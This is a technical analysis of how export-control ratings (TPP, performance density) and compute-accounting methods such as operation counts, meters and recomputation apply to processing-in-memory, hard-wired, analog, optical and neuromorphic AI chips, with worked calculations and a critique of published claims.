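HBM-PIM is fairly easy to classify. A stack has a TPP of about 19 and mostly stores data, so it counts as memory and is controlled. AiM is harder. Its connections carry 64 gigabytes per second and its package covers 168 square millimetres, a density of about 0.4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. But at full speed its arithmetic units read about 1,000 gigabytes per second from the banks, which raises the density to about 6. The entry specifies only "memory bandwidth". This most naturally means the speed at the connections, so AiM is probably not controlled, even though it is designed to provide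 the higher speed.

Future memory could fall between the two categories. An HBM stack sits on a base die, a layer of logic that connects it to the processor. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes the move to custom base dies and "compute under memory". Suppose a maker adds arithmetic units with a TPP of 1,000 to the base die. If officials classify the stack as memory, it needs a licence for China. If they decide that its dominant function is processing, the entry's memory part doesn't apply, and its TPP is too low for the processor parts. The entry doesn't define "dominant function". Adding arithmetic to a controlled memory could thus free it from control.

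BIS could keep such a stack under the memory part until it reached the processor thresholds. The rule would need careful wording, because it would otherwise also cover ordinary processors that come with HBM and fall below the thresholds.

The classification also affects the limit of 12,000,000 TPP on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster note that the rule leaves out the memory part of 3A090, so arithmetic done inside a controlled memory does not count towards the limit. This makes little difference for now, because reaching the limit would take 625,000 HBM-PIM stacks.

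Performance density is undefined for some of these chips, because it counts only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors, which they lack. GSI's previous chip comes from the 28-nanometre generation, which the US regulation *Legacy semiconductor* (eCFR) associates with planar transistors. HBM-PIM does its arithmetic on DRAM dies, which may not count as logic dies. But density only matters once TPP reaches 1,600, which would take 84 HBM-PIM stacks in one package.

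Emer and Sze show how DRAM cells can do logic themselves, a technique that might avoid the processor parts, since those require a "digital processing unit". The chip connects three cells to one wire, and the wire settles on the value that at least two of them hold. The result is therefore 1 only when both of the first two cells hold a 1 if the third holds a 0, but when either does if the third holds a 1. Long sequences of these steps can multiply numbers without a separate arithmetic unit. Each multiplication is slow, but a great many columns can work at once.

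### A guard with less to watch

A FlexHEG-style guard on the path between processor and memory could estimate work from the data passing through. To process a single token, a GPU running a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs moves a million parameters along that path, or 2 megabytes at 16 bits each. If the arithmetic happens beside the DRAM banks, only the inputs and outputs need to travel, about 4 kilobytes, so the same work produces 500 times less traffic.

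The gap is narrower when many tokens share each read. For one large matrix multiplication of about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, GSI estimates that Gemini-II exchanges about 350 megabytes with its DRAM, and that Nvidia's Orin, a small GPU module, exchanges about 4.9 gigabytes. A guard calibrated on Orin would count about a fourteenth of the work Gemini-II did.

For HBM-PIM and AiM, the guard could count commands instead of bytes. Their arithmetic units work only when the processor sends an instruction along the same path as the data, and each instruction triggers a fixed amount of arithmetic. One AiM command can make 16 banks do 16 multiply-accumulates each, so a thousand such commands mean 512,000 operations. Counting commands wouldn't work for UPMEM, because its cores run their own programs once the host has started them, and the guard would need to know the program.

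In Corsair, the path between parameters and multipliers lies inside the SRAM arrays, so no outside device can reach it. A guard could still record the parameters as they enter the package and the results as they leave. The verifier would then have to calculate the number of operations from the model.

Recomputation is easier on some of these chips than on a GPU. Integer additions give the same total in any order, as long as the running total has enough bits. A verifier could therefore repeat Gemini-II's integer matrix multiplications on any digital chip and expect every bit to match. Steps that use floating-point numbers would still need the same precautions as on a GPU.

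### A model that cannot change

Taalas built its HC1, a technology demonstrator, around Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model. The chip covers 815 square millimetres and has 53 billion transistors. That is fewer than seven transistors per parameter, about as many as SRAM needs to store a single bit.

The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports that the chip retains some SRAM for fine-tuned parameters and for the KV cache, which holds intermediate results from the conversation so far. An owner can therefore load an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the model's behaviour. Any larger change requires a new chip, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). AMD announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas and expected to complete the deal in the fourth quarter.

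Fixing the model makes usage simple to bound. At 17,000 tokens per second, the chip does:

17,000 × 2 × 8 × 10⁹ = 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

At that rate, one HC1 running nonstop for a year would generate about 540 billion tokens and perform 8.6 × 10²¹ operations. A regulator can calculate this maximum from the number of chips and the elapsed time, without a meter or an assumption about utilisation. Nearly 1,200 HC1s would have to generate training data for a full year to add 10²⁵ operations to a developer's training count.

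The bound may be too low because Taalas gives the speed for each user, and the chip's total speed is higher if it can process several users' tokens in different layers at once. Taalas would have to disclose the total speed, or an inspector could measure it, which is easier than usual because the chip runs only one program. The bound also covers only the amount of computing, and an adapter could change which requests the model refuses without changing that amount.

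The export rating is much less informative for HC1. It depends on the length of the numbers that the chip multiplies by its fixed parameters. At the per-user speed, 8-bit numbers would give a TPP of about 2,200 and a density of 2.7, which would put the chip outside the controls. 16-bit numbers would give about 4,400 and 5.3, which would put it under the more lenient part of them. Either way, the rating counts HC1 as general computing capacity, although the chip can't train anything and runs a model that anyone can download. Researchers who convert chips to H100-equivalents should leave hard-wired ones out of estimates of training capacity.

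Owners could replace such chips often. *失业小哥7000行代码，复刻了AMD重金收购的AI芯片！* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese news report, says a new version can be produced in as little as two months. But each new model requires a new foundry order, which gives regulators a record they don't get when a developer loads new parameters onto a GPU. A large model would also be conspicuous, because at HC1's density 1.6 trillion parameters would fill 200 chips, each with a different part of the model in its wiring.

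## Analog accelerators

Gemini-II performs one multiplication in dozens of steps, which a programmer can list. An analog accelerator multiplies without such steps, by combining currents, charges or light and measuring the result, which varies slightly each time because of noise.

### Voltages in, currents out

The most common design is a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at every crossing. It multiplies a matrix (a layer's parameters) by a list of numbers (the layer's inputs) like this:

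1. Before the job starts, a programming circuit sets each resistor's conductance, which is how easily it lets current through, to represent one parameter. A negative parameter takes a pair of resistors, one subtracted from the other.
2. A converter turns each input into a voltage on one row of the grid.
3. Each resistor passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance.
4. The currents in a column add up on their shared wire. With 0.1 volts across 10 microsiemens and 0.2 volts across 20, the currents are 1 and 4 microamps, so the column carries 5.
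5. A converter at the end of each column measures the total and turns it back into a digital number.

Suppose a 256 × 256 array does this every 100 nanoseconds. Each of its 65,536 resistors does one multiply-accumulate per read, so the speed is:

2 × 65,536 ÷ (100 × 10⁻⁹) = 1.3 × 10¹² operations per second

An engineer can calculate this peak as easily as a GPU's, by counting reads instead of clock cycles. The simple array therefore has a well-defined operation count but no obvious bit length.

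### Charge and light

*A Microprocessor implemented in 65nm CMOS with Configurable and Bit-scalable Accelerator* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes a chip from Princeton University that adds up charge instead of current. Each memory cell multiplies a stored bit by an input bit with ordinary digital switches and stores the result as charge on a capacitor. The chip then connects the capacitors in a column, and their charge evens out to a voltage that shows how many of the results were 1. For longer numbers, the chip handles one pair of bits at a time, and digital circuits combine the totals.

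Capacitors are more predictable than resistors because their capacitance depends mainly on their shape. *A Programmable Embedded Microprocessor for Bit-scalable In-memory Computing* (Jia, Valavi and colleagues, 2019) puts the match between cells at better than 14 bits. The start-up EnCharge AI grew out of this research.

In an optical chip, the brightness of a beam can represent the input. An adjustable element dims the beam in proportion to the parameter, and a light detector adds up the beams that reach it. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) describe two such processors in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*. PACE, made by their own company, Lightelligence, has a 64 × 64 array and takes 3 nanoseconds per multiplication. Envise, made by the American company Lightmatter, has four 128 × 128 arrays and does 65.5 trillion operations per second, which works out to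 one read every 2 nanoseconds.

US export entry 3A090 covers chips with "digital processing units", so it is unclear whether the entry covers analog arrays. The Princeton design fits that description best because its cells multiply digitally and only the addition is analog. A grid of resistors fits only if officials treat the array and its converters as one unit.

The EU's list of controlled goods avoids the need for a count by naming a type of machine. The version in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020) covers "optical computers" at any speed, but defines them as machines whose logic elements are based on "directly coupled optical devices". Envise passes its results to electronics after each multiplication, so it probably falls outside the definition.

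### Four bits or eight

An analog chip's total processing performance (TPP) depends on which bit length officials use. For a chip with 200 of the example arrays, which does 262 trillion operations per second, the rating could be any of these:

| What sets the bit length | Bits | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The input converters | 8 | 2,097 |
| The accuracy left after noise | 6 | 1,573 |
| The number of distinct resistor settings | 4 | 1,049 |

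The controls start at 1,600, so only the 8-bit rating could make the chip subject to them. The rule's wording supports that rating, although the rating overstates the chip's capability. A digital processor that multiplied 8-bit inputs by 4-bit parameters would keep the exact sum of 256 products, which takes 20 bits, but an 8-bit converter at the end of an analog column can distinguish only 256 levels.

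Noise lowers the real figure further. PACE averages 7.61 bits of accuracy, or an error of about half a percent. Larger arrays tend to be less accurate. Jia, Valavi and colleagues estimate that doubling an array's rows and columns halves its signal-to-noise ratio, although it also quadruples the number of operations per read.

TPP also varies oddly with number format. A GPU's TPP is usually about the same at 4 bits as at 8. An analog array that takes each input as a single voltage can run at the same speed with 4-bit or 8-bit converters, so switching from 4-bit to 8-bit converters doubles its TPP. If the array takes inputs one bit at a time, 8-bit inputs need twice as many reads as 4-bit inputs, and TPP stays constant. The Princeton chip splits both inputs and parameters into single bits, so its TPP falls from 4.7 with 1-bit numbers to 1.2 with 4-bit numbers and 0.6 with 8-bit numbers. The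 export rule would use the highest of these figures.

Designers can also trade speed for precision. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, by Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, reviews ways to do so, such as spreading one number across several devices or repeating a calculation to correct its error. Single devices are becoming more precise too. USC Viterbi's *New Chip Design to Enable Arbitrarily High Precision with Analog Memories* (2024) reports 11 bits per device on a chip from the start-up TetraMem. A maker could therefore honestly advertise several bit lengths for the same array.

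Small analog chips could already be dense enough to fall under the strictest controls. IBM's HERMES core uses phase-change memory, whose material conducts better as more of it becomes crystalline. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a paper whose title gives the core's speed as 1.59 trillion operations per second per square millimetre. That gives a performance density of 12.7 at 8 bits and 6.4 at 4 bits, both above the 5.92 threshold. Reaching a TPP of 1,600 would take 126 square millimetres of these cores at 8 bits, or 252 at 4 bits. The other circuits on a real chip would lower the density.

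### Solving equations in one physical step

Counting operations no longer works when the array runs in reverse. Normally a user supplies the inputs x, and the array returns b, the product of its matrix A and x. In an equation solver, the user supplies b and the circuit finds the x that would produce it. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains that amplifiers feed voltages back into the array and adjust them until the currents from the array cancel the currents that represent b. The voltages at that point are the solution x.

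A digital computer would typically solve such a system by elimination, subtracting multiples of one equation from the others until each unknown stands alone. With n equations, each round takes about twice the square of the number of equations left, so the total is about:

2 × (n² + (n − 1)² + … + 1²) ≈ (2/3)n³ operations

The analog circuit does none of these subtractions. Zuo, Wang and colleagues, who built a solver at Peking University, nevertheless calculate its speed by dividing the "equivalent" number of digital operations by the solution time (*Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, 2025). Their circuit settled in about 120 nanoseconds for four equations. The table shows the speeds this method would give if larger circuits settled equally fast.

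| Equations | Operations by elimination | Operations if each resistor multiplies once (2n²) | Speed by elimination (trillion per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 43 | 32 | 0.0004 |
| 32 | 21,845 | 2,048 | 0.18 |
| 128 | 1.4 million | 32,768 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 667 million | 2 million | 5,600 |

The speed in the last column rises with the cube of the problem size, while the time stays the same. The real settling time also depends on the matrix and the required precision, so the circuit has no single top speed that a datasheet could list.

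Choosing another digital method changes the count again. The conjugate gradient method, for example, improves a guess by repeatedly multiplying by the matrix. If it needed 20 rounds for 1,000 equations, it would take about 40 million operations, a seventeenth as many as elimination. *Memristive Linear Algebra* (2024) calls it "unfair" to describe analog inversion as one step, partly because just storing the matrix takes work proportional to n². A regulator could name one digital method as the standard, but the resulting count would be a convention.

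Precision also complicates compute accounting. In one of the Peking team's tests, a single analog solution was accurate to only about 2.4 bits. The system corrects this by multiplying the approximate solution by a more precise copy of the matrix, measuring the remaining error and solving again for the correction. Each cycle adds about 3 bits, and the team reached 24 bits in nine or ten cycles on problems with up to 16 equations.

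In one test with four equations and 12-bit numbers, three cycles required 288 array multiplications. These used 16 resistors each and amounted to 9,216 very short operations, not counting the solving circuit. Solving the same problem by elimination would take 43 long operations, so the two counts differ by a factor of more than 200.

Peking University (2025) carried a news report that the design could eventually run 1,000 times faster than processors such as Nvidia's H100. The paper, however, compares the design with just one of the H100's thousands of cores, and it assumes larger arrays and faster circuits than the team has built. Each core in that comparison does a few billion operations per second, so a design 1,000 times faster would do a few trillion, far fewer than a whole H100. A rating based on the news report would therefore be too high by a factor of thousands.

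Equation solving plays little part in most AI training today, but it could matter for second-order methods, which use the curvature of the error to choose better updates. Ulmann and colleagues cite work that uses analog inversion for such methods.

### Light going round a loop

Microsoft's analog optical computer raises the same problem during inference. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine in which 16 tiny lights shine through a panel that holds 256 parameters. Detectors add up the light, and analog electronics process the totals and set the lights again. Each loop takes about 20 nanoseconds. The signal circulates without a clock or digital conversion until it stops changing, and the machine then reads out the answer.

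A digital simulation of the machine needs about nine trips to reach an answer, or 9 × 256 × 2 = 4,608 operations. The real signal keeps circulating for another 320 trips while the machine samples it for 6.4 microseconds. Including those trips raises the count to about 168,000 operations for the same answer. Observing the machine can't settle which count is right, because the instruments sample only once every eight trips.

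Kalinin and colleagues project that a machine with 100 million parameters would do 400,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, using 800 watts. That rate equals two operations per parameter, repeated two billion times a second, and they give the components' bandwidth as 2 GHz. The projection seems to treat this bandwidth as a clock rate. Counting one multiplication per 20-nanosecond trip would give a fortieth of the projected speed.

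At the projected speed, the machine would have a TPP of 3.2 million, about 200 times the H200's. But TPP in the export-control entry is a rating for integrated circuits, and this machine does its multiplication as light crosses a panel between separate components.

Theorists have a more principled measure of analog work, which is the length of the path that the voltages trace from start to solution. Ulmann and colleagues explain that running time won't do, because an engineer can speed up the same calculation by rescaling the circuit. The path's length doesn't change with speed. An idealised analog computer can solve a problem with a path of polynomial length exactly when a digital computer can solve it in a polynomial number of steps. This relates how the two kinds of work grow with problem size, but it doesn't give a way to convert path length into FLOPs. To measure the path, an inspector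 would also have to record every voltage in the machine.

### Checking noisy results

An exact rerun isn't possible on an analog chip because of noise, and also because drift slowly changes the stored parameters and no two arrays hold quite the same values. Ulmann and colleagues note that developers have to train or at least fine-tune a network on the particular hardware that will run it. PACE even adjusts its noise to help search for solutions to optimisation problems.

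Some analog designs can give exact results because they keep their possible results further apart than the noise. The Princeton chip has 2,304 rows, too many for its 8-bit converters to distinguish every possible total. If it uses no more than 255 rows, each total has its own level and the chip can match integer arithmetic exactly. A verifier could then require identical bits, but about nine-tenths of the rows would be unused. The Peking team's multiplication circuit used 3-bit parameters and took its input one bit at a time, which let it return all 1,152 numbers in one test exactly right.

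Solutions to a system of linear equations Ax = b are also easy to check, because a verifier can multiply A by x and see whether the result is b. For 1,000 equations, this takes 2 million operations, compared with 667 million to solve them by elimination. This check confirms the answer but doesn't show how much work the chip did to find it.

For other analog results, a statistical tolerance could probably replace exact recomputation. Microsoft's machine gave the same label as its digital simulation for 99.8 percent of test images. At that rate, a machine running the declared model should disagree with the simulation on about 20 of 10,000 images, give or take 4 or 5. A substitute model that agreed only 99 percent of the time would disagree on about 100, well outside that range.

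Checking text generation needs more care because one different token can change all the later ones. A verifier can avoid this problem by giving the model the provider's earlier tokens at each step and checking only the next one.

Choosing the tolerance is the harder problem. Chips differ from one another and drift over time, so inspectors would have to measure each one's normal error with known inputs and repeat the test from time to time. An owner who made a chip look noisier during those tests would get a wider tolerance, which could hide cheating later. The tests of statistical tolerances described earlier all used GPUs, so it is unclear how wide the tolerance would have to be for a large analog system.

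Training on analog hardware would be harder to check than inference. To replay one training step, a verifier must first read out the parameters, and this measurement is imprecise. If a typical update is smaller than the measurement error, the verifier can't tell whether the step took place.

### Counting converter readings

The metering proposals described earlier count arithmetic units, memory traffic or clock cycles. An analog chip may offer something better: the readings of the converters at the ends of its columns. This is an inference from how the arrays work, and nobody appears to have tested it. Each reading is a digital event that a counter can record, and it stands for a known maximum amount of analog work:

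operations ≤ 2 × rows in the array × converter readings

On Envise, each read produces 512 column totals, and each total is the sum of 128 products. That makes 2 × 128 × 512 = 131,072 operations per read, which matches the figure calculated from the size of its arrays. This is only an upper limit, because some rows may be idle. Converting reads to operations also requires the number format. The Princeton chip takes 16 reads to produce one total with 4-bit inputs and 4-bit parameters, so a meter that ignored the format would overcount operations by a factor of 16.

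Such a meter works without figures for the chip's top speed or utilisation. It works best when the chip converts its results after every layer, as many designs do. But converters can use more energy and chip area than the analog arithmetic, so designers have a strong reason to remove them. Ulmann and colleagues describe an ideal accelerator that stays analog until the final output. On that chip, or in Microsoft's loop, one reading could represent any number of multiplications, and the meter would miss most of the work.

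### Small models and little training

So far, researchers have adapted only small language models for analog chips. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that the models in earlier studies had 1 to 3 billion parameters. One obstacle to using larger models is storage. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* mentions an IBM chip with 64 in-memory cores. If each core holds a 256 × 256 array, the chip stores 4.2 million parameters, and a model with 3 billion would fill more than 700 chips.

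In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a cluster of 16 analog chips that, like those of the American company Mythic, are based on flash memory. They found that diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds, tolerate 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in their parameters as models that write one token at a time. Switching to diffusion models would also affect the operation count. A model that processes the whole passage in each of 64 rounds does about 64 times as much arithmetic as the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token.

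Training is harder than inference on analog accelerators because the parameters change at every step. Resistive devices respond unevenly to programming and wear out, and rewriting an array is slow. Even on the Princeton chip, which stores its parameters in SRAM, loading a full matrix takes about 18,000 clock cycles, as long as about 740 one-bit multiplications by that matrix. Large batches would spread the loading time over many examples, but they wouldn't reduce the wear on resistive devices.

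The backward pass is a further obstacle because it usually needs its own analog circuits, and small mismatches between these and the forward circuits distort the weight updates. Developers can do part of the calculation digitally, but then they need converters between each layer and the next.

Equilibrium propagation trains a circuit without a backward pass. The circuit first settles freely for a given input, then settles again while a weak force pushes its output towards the right answer. Each device's update depends only on the difference between its own voltages in the two states, so imperfections do less harm. If developers trained a large model this way, the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token would no longer describe what the hardware did. Four of those six operations are for the backward pass, which this method doesn't have, and neither round of settling has a definite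 number of operations to count instead.

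## Neuromorphic chips

The largest neuromorphic chips are digital, so a counter could record each of their operations, which isn't possible inside an analog array. However, the total varies with the input, which makes accounting difficult.

### Spikes and synaptic operations

A spiking neuron stores one number, its state. When a spike arrives over a connection, the chip adds that connection's weight (one of the model's parameters) to the state. The state leaks between spikes. Once the state passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the state has leaked to 0.5. A spike over a connection with weight 0.3 raises the state to 0.8, a second one immediately after raises it to 1.1, and the neuron fires.

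Each of those additions is a synaptic operation. It involves no multiplication, because a plain spike always has the value 1.

Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, describe how a real chip does this. SpiNNaker2, developed mainly in Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small processor cores that simulate neurons in software, typically in steps of one millisecond:

1. A timer wakes all the cores.
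2. Each core goes through the spikes that arrived during the previous step, looks up which of its neurons they reach and adds the weights.
3. The core updates the state of every neuron, including the leak.
4. Neurons above the threshold send spikes to other cores.

The work in step 2 depends on the number of spikes, and the work in step 3 on the number of neurons.

The ordinary layer in the earlier example, with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, needs two million operations. If 5 percent of the inputs spike, 50 spikes each reach 1,000 neurons, which makes 50,000 additions. That is 40 times fewer operations, with a factor of 20 from the silent inputs and a factor of 2 from the missing multiplications. If busier data makes 10 percent of the inputs spike, the same layer does 100,000 additions.

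But a spiking network usually needs many time steps to produce an answer. At 5 percent activity, the layer has done as much computation as the ordinary one after 40 steps. Balaji and Madireddy (2025), in *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks*, report that existing methods of converting a language model to spiking form need many steps to work well.

### NeuroBench's counts

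Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroBench*, offer a candidate for a standard unit. NeuroBench is a set of benchmarks that universities and companies developed together to compare neuromorphic systems with ordinary ones. It gives three counts of synaptic operations for each pass through a model:

- The dense count includes every connection, whether or not anything passes over it.
- Effective multiply-accumulates leave out zero weights and zero inputs, and cover inputs that can take many values.
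- Effective accumulates leave out the same zeros, and cover inputs that are only ever 0 or 1, such as spikes.

A regulator could keep the existing convention without needing a chip rating by counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations and each accumulate as one.

One of the benchmarks tests recognition of spoken keywords. The spiking network does 365,000 additions per pass and needs 200 passes per recording, for a total of 73 million additions. The ordinary network needs one pass with 7.85 million effective multiply-accumulates, or 15.7 million operations. The spiking network therefore does more than four times as many operations and is also less accurate.

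The effective counts require a record of what happened inside the network, and average activity is a poor substitute. In an object-detection network that Yik and colleagues tested, neurons output zero 63 percent of the time, yet the network still needed 87 percent of its dense operations. This was because normalisation layers turned many of the zeros into nonzero values, and because the quieter neurons tended to have fewer connections.

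A regulator can calculate the dense count from just the model and the number of passes. Because this count is at least as high as the effective counts, the regulator could use it as a ceiling and ask for detailed logs only if it exceeded the legal threshold.

NeuroBench's counts leave out the work of updating neurons, which can be most of the work when activity is low. If only one input of the example layer spikes, the chip does 1,000 additions, while applying a leak and checking a threshold for 1,000 neurons takes about 2,000 operations. The counts also apply only to digital chips that work in time steps, not yet to analog neurons.

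### One machine, two speeds

Intel's Hala Point system, announced in 2024, contains 1,152 Loihi 2 neuromorphic chips. Intel gives its speed as up to 20 petaops (20,000 trillion operations per second) and as over 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second. The table shows the total processing performance (TPP) calculated from each figure.

| Figure used | Trillion operations per second | TPP, whole system | TPP per chip |
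| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 petaops | 20,000 | 160,000 | 139 |
| 380 trillion synapses, two operations each | 760 | 6,080 | 5.3 |
| 380 trillion synapses, one operation each | 380 | 3,040 | 2.6 |

The first two rows differ by a factor of 26, possibly because of how Intel counted operations. According to a footnote on its page, Intel measured efficiency on a network with 90 percent of the connections removed and only 10 percent of the neurons active, which leaves one multiply-accumulate in 100. The 20 petaops figure seems to come from the same test. If it includes the skipped operations, the machine performed only about 200 trillion operations per second, well within the 760 trillion in the second row. Intel doesn't explain how it counted, but this looks like the same sparsity problem as with wafer-scale chips.

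The export rule counts only dense speed, so the second row is the better reading. A single Loihi 2 falls far below the control threshold on any reading. To reach a TPP of 4,800, a package would need 35 of the chips at the first rate or 910 at the second. Researchers who estimate computing capacity would count Hala Point as about ten H100s at the first rate, but less than half of one at the second.

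SpiNNaker2 has a much larger gap for a different reason. Each core has a grid of 64 multiply-accumulate units for ordinary neural networks, which gives the chip a theoretical peak of:

152 × 64 × 2 × 300 × 10⁶ = 5.8 × 10¹² operations per second

Scholze and colleagues measured up to 4.5 trillion operations per second on the chip's arithmetic grids. The same chip handles only about 1.8 billion synaptic events per second, because it processes spikes in software on its cores. Both figures are correct, though the first is about 2,500 times the second. An export official would rate the chip by its grids, but a meter attached to them would miss the spikes.

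### NorthPole and the argument against thresholds

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that compute thresholds don't fit neuromorphic systems at all. Thresholds assume that more computation means more capability. Neuromorphic chips compute only in response to events and use very little energy, so a highly capable system could stay below any threshold based on FLOPs.

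Kashif and colleagues' main evidence is NorthPole, an IBM chip. Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 NorthPole cards (*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, 2024). The cards produced 28,356 tokens per second on 672 watts, about 73 times as many tokens per second per watt as an H100. Kashif and colleagues write that event-driven designs have no one-to-one conversion to FLOPs, and suggest that NorthPole does roughly 100 times fewer operations than the H100.

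IBM's own papers contradict this. NorthPole is a digital chip that multiplies matrices. Each of its 256 cores does 2,048 operations per clock cycle on 8-bit integers, 4,096 on 4-bit ones and 8,192 on 2-bit ones, and IBM (2023) gave the same figures in a conference talk. The Next Platform reports that the clock runs at 25 to 425 MHz, and that NorthPole's predecessor, TrueNorth, lacked such a clock. The top speed is therefore:

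256 × 2,048 × 425 × 10⁶ = 223 × 10¹² operations per second

DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, rate a rack of 288 cards at 60 peta-ops with 8-bit numbers. The resulting 208 trillion operations per second per card correspond to a clock of about 400 MHz, so the sources agree. At its top clock speed, the chip has a TPP of about 1,780. Its performance density of about 2.2 is too low for the export controls to apply at that TPP, but officials can rate the chip as easily as a GPU.

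The number of operations per token doesn't change either. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 billion operations per token on any chip that doesn't skip zeros. IBM ran the same model on NorthPole and the GPUs, so NorthPole can't have done 100 times fewer operations. It did use lower precision, with 4-bit activations instead of the GPUs' 16-bit ones. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute its performance mainly to fast on-chip memory and secondarily to lower precision.

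The energy advantage is real, but its size depends on how many requests each chip handles at once:

| Chip | Requests at once | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per second per watt | NorthPole's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 1 | 2.46 | 0.58 | 73-fold |
| H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 8.8-fold |
| L4, a low-power Nvidia GPU | 64 | 46.34 | 19.18 | 2.2-fold |
| NorthPole | 28 | 0.99 | 42.19 | |

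IBM chose the first row because the GPU responds fastest there. That is a reasonable comparison for a chip built to respond quickly, but a poor estimate of how much energy the chip would save in a busy data centre. IBM also assumed that a GPU draws the same power whatever its load, which may understate the GPUs' efficiency.

A training threshold would apply to this model in the usual way. IBM trained it on other hardware, using about a trillion tokens, before loading it onto the NorthPole cards. The model method therefore gives 6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²² operations for training.

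Kashif and colleagues could still be right about chips that actually use spikes, though they give no example of a spiking system that became highly capable after very little computation. A count of such a system's operations would be well defined but a bad guide to risk.

### Learning on the chip

Some neuromorphic chips can change their own weights while they run. In one common method, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the chip strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it if it fires just after. The update needs only information about those two neurons, so there is no backward pass. Loihi 2 has circuits for this, and SpiNNaker2 can do it in software.

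Neuromorphic chips that let a model keep learning after release would blur the line between training and inference, as Kashif and colleagues argue. A developer can normally add up the operations that went into a model before release. If the model keeps learning, the total keeps growing, and the same operations both produce answers for the user and help train the model. Suppose a company sells 1,000 robots that start with identical weights and learn from their surroundings. After a year there are 1,000 different models, and a regulator would have to decide whether to add their operation counts together.

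Kashif and colleagues cite IBM's NorthPole paper when they describe continuous learning, but NorthPole is again the wrong example. In that paper, the host computer loads the weights before the job starts, and the weights then stay fixed.

On-chip learning also makes recomputation harder. Kashif and colleagues say the weight changes are inherently difficult to record, freeze or reproduce. This claim is plausible for analog chips but too strong for digital ones. SpiNNaker2 keeps its weights in ordinary SRAM, and its network supports messages that can read any address on any chip in the system. An inspector with this access could pause the machine and copy the weights.

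Replaying the learning is harder than copying its result. The verifier would need everything the chip had sensed since the last copy, with the right timing, and a robot's owner is unlikely to keep a year of camera data. On SpiNNaker2, cores can also fall out of sync when they have too many spikes to process, so even a complete record might not reproduce the same weights. Loihi 2 avoids this problem because its cores wait for one another at each time step, as *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains. The model in that paper also uses fixed-point numbers, which avoid the rounding differences of floating point.

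### Energy per inference and a log of weight changes

Kashif and colleagues propose two ways to replace FLOP counts. The first is to require makers of chips for small devices to publish the energy each chip uses to produce one output on a standard benchmark. They cite about 0.0025 millijoules for Loihi 2 to classify a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for GPUs.

This measures efficiency, but it can't replace a count. A chip that uses half the energy per answer can give twice as many answers for the same electricity. An inspector could combine the figure with a site's power meter readings to estimate how many outputs the site produced, but the estimate would be rough. At the rates in the table above, a kilowatt-hour yields about 2 million tokens on an H100 handling one request at a time, 17 million on an H100 handling 16 at once, and 150 million on NorthPole.

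The energy figure can vary even for one model on one chip. Scholze and colleagues ran a gesture-recognition network on SpiNNaker2 at three power settings. Accuracy was the same each time, but the energy used was 0.74, 1.02 and 2.01 joules, and a chip maker would naturally publish the lowest figure.

Their second proposal is a log of weight changes. Many neuromorphic chips, they write, can raise a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule changes a weight. The log would record:

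weight-change ratio = weights changed in a period ÷ all weights

A low, steady ratio would suggest a mostly frozen model, and a sudden rise would suggest learning or tampering. Tracking this ratio is the better proposal, because it addresses whether the model is still changing on the chip and doesn't require anyone to copy the weights. A regulator could use it to decide when a released model needs a fresh evaluation.

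However, the ratio doesn't measure how much training took place. A weight that changes once in the period counts the same as one that changes a thousand times. A running total of all updates would be more useful for compute accounting, and could come from the same flags. The flags may also miss new weights loaded from outside, since no learning rule is involved. The log is also only as trustworthy as the chip that writes it. Kashif and colleagues haven't tested the idea, and NeuroBench's metrics include nothing like it.

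### What the chips can run and train

Language models on spiking hardware are still small. Abreu and colleagues adapted a model with 370 million parameters for Loihi 2. They put one block of it on a single chip and used preliminary tests, including on a 32-chip system, to estimate that the whole model would run at 41.5 tokens per second and use 405 millijoules per token. Models of similar size on a small Nvidia module, the Jetson Orin Nano, ran at about 15 tokens per second and used 700 to 900 millijoules per token for most text lengths.

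Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, trained the same model further to make more of its activations zero. Multiply-accumulates per token fell from 307 million to 95 million, and the average score on reasoning tests fell from 41.9 to 39.7 percent. They project 224 tokens per second on Loihi 2 but haven't run the sparse model there. They call the design the only billion-parameter language model deployed on neuromorphic hardware, although the Loihi 2 measurements they build on are for the 370-million-parameter version.

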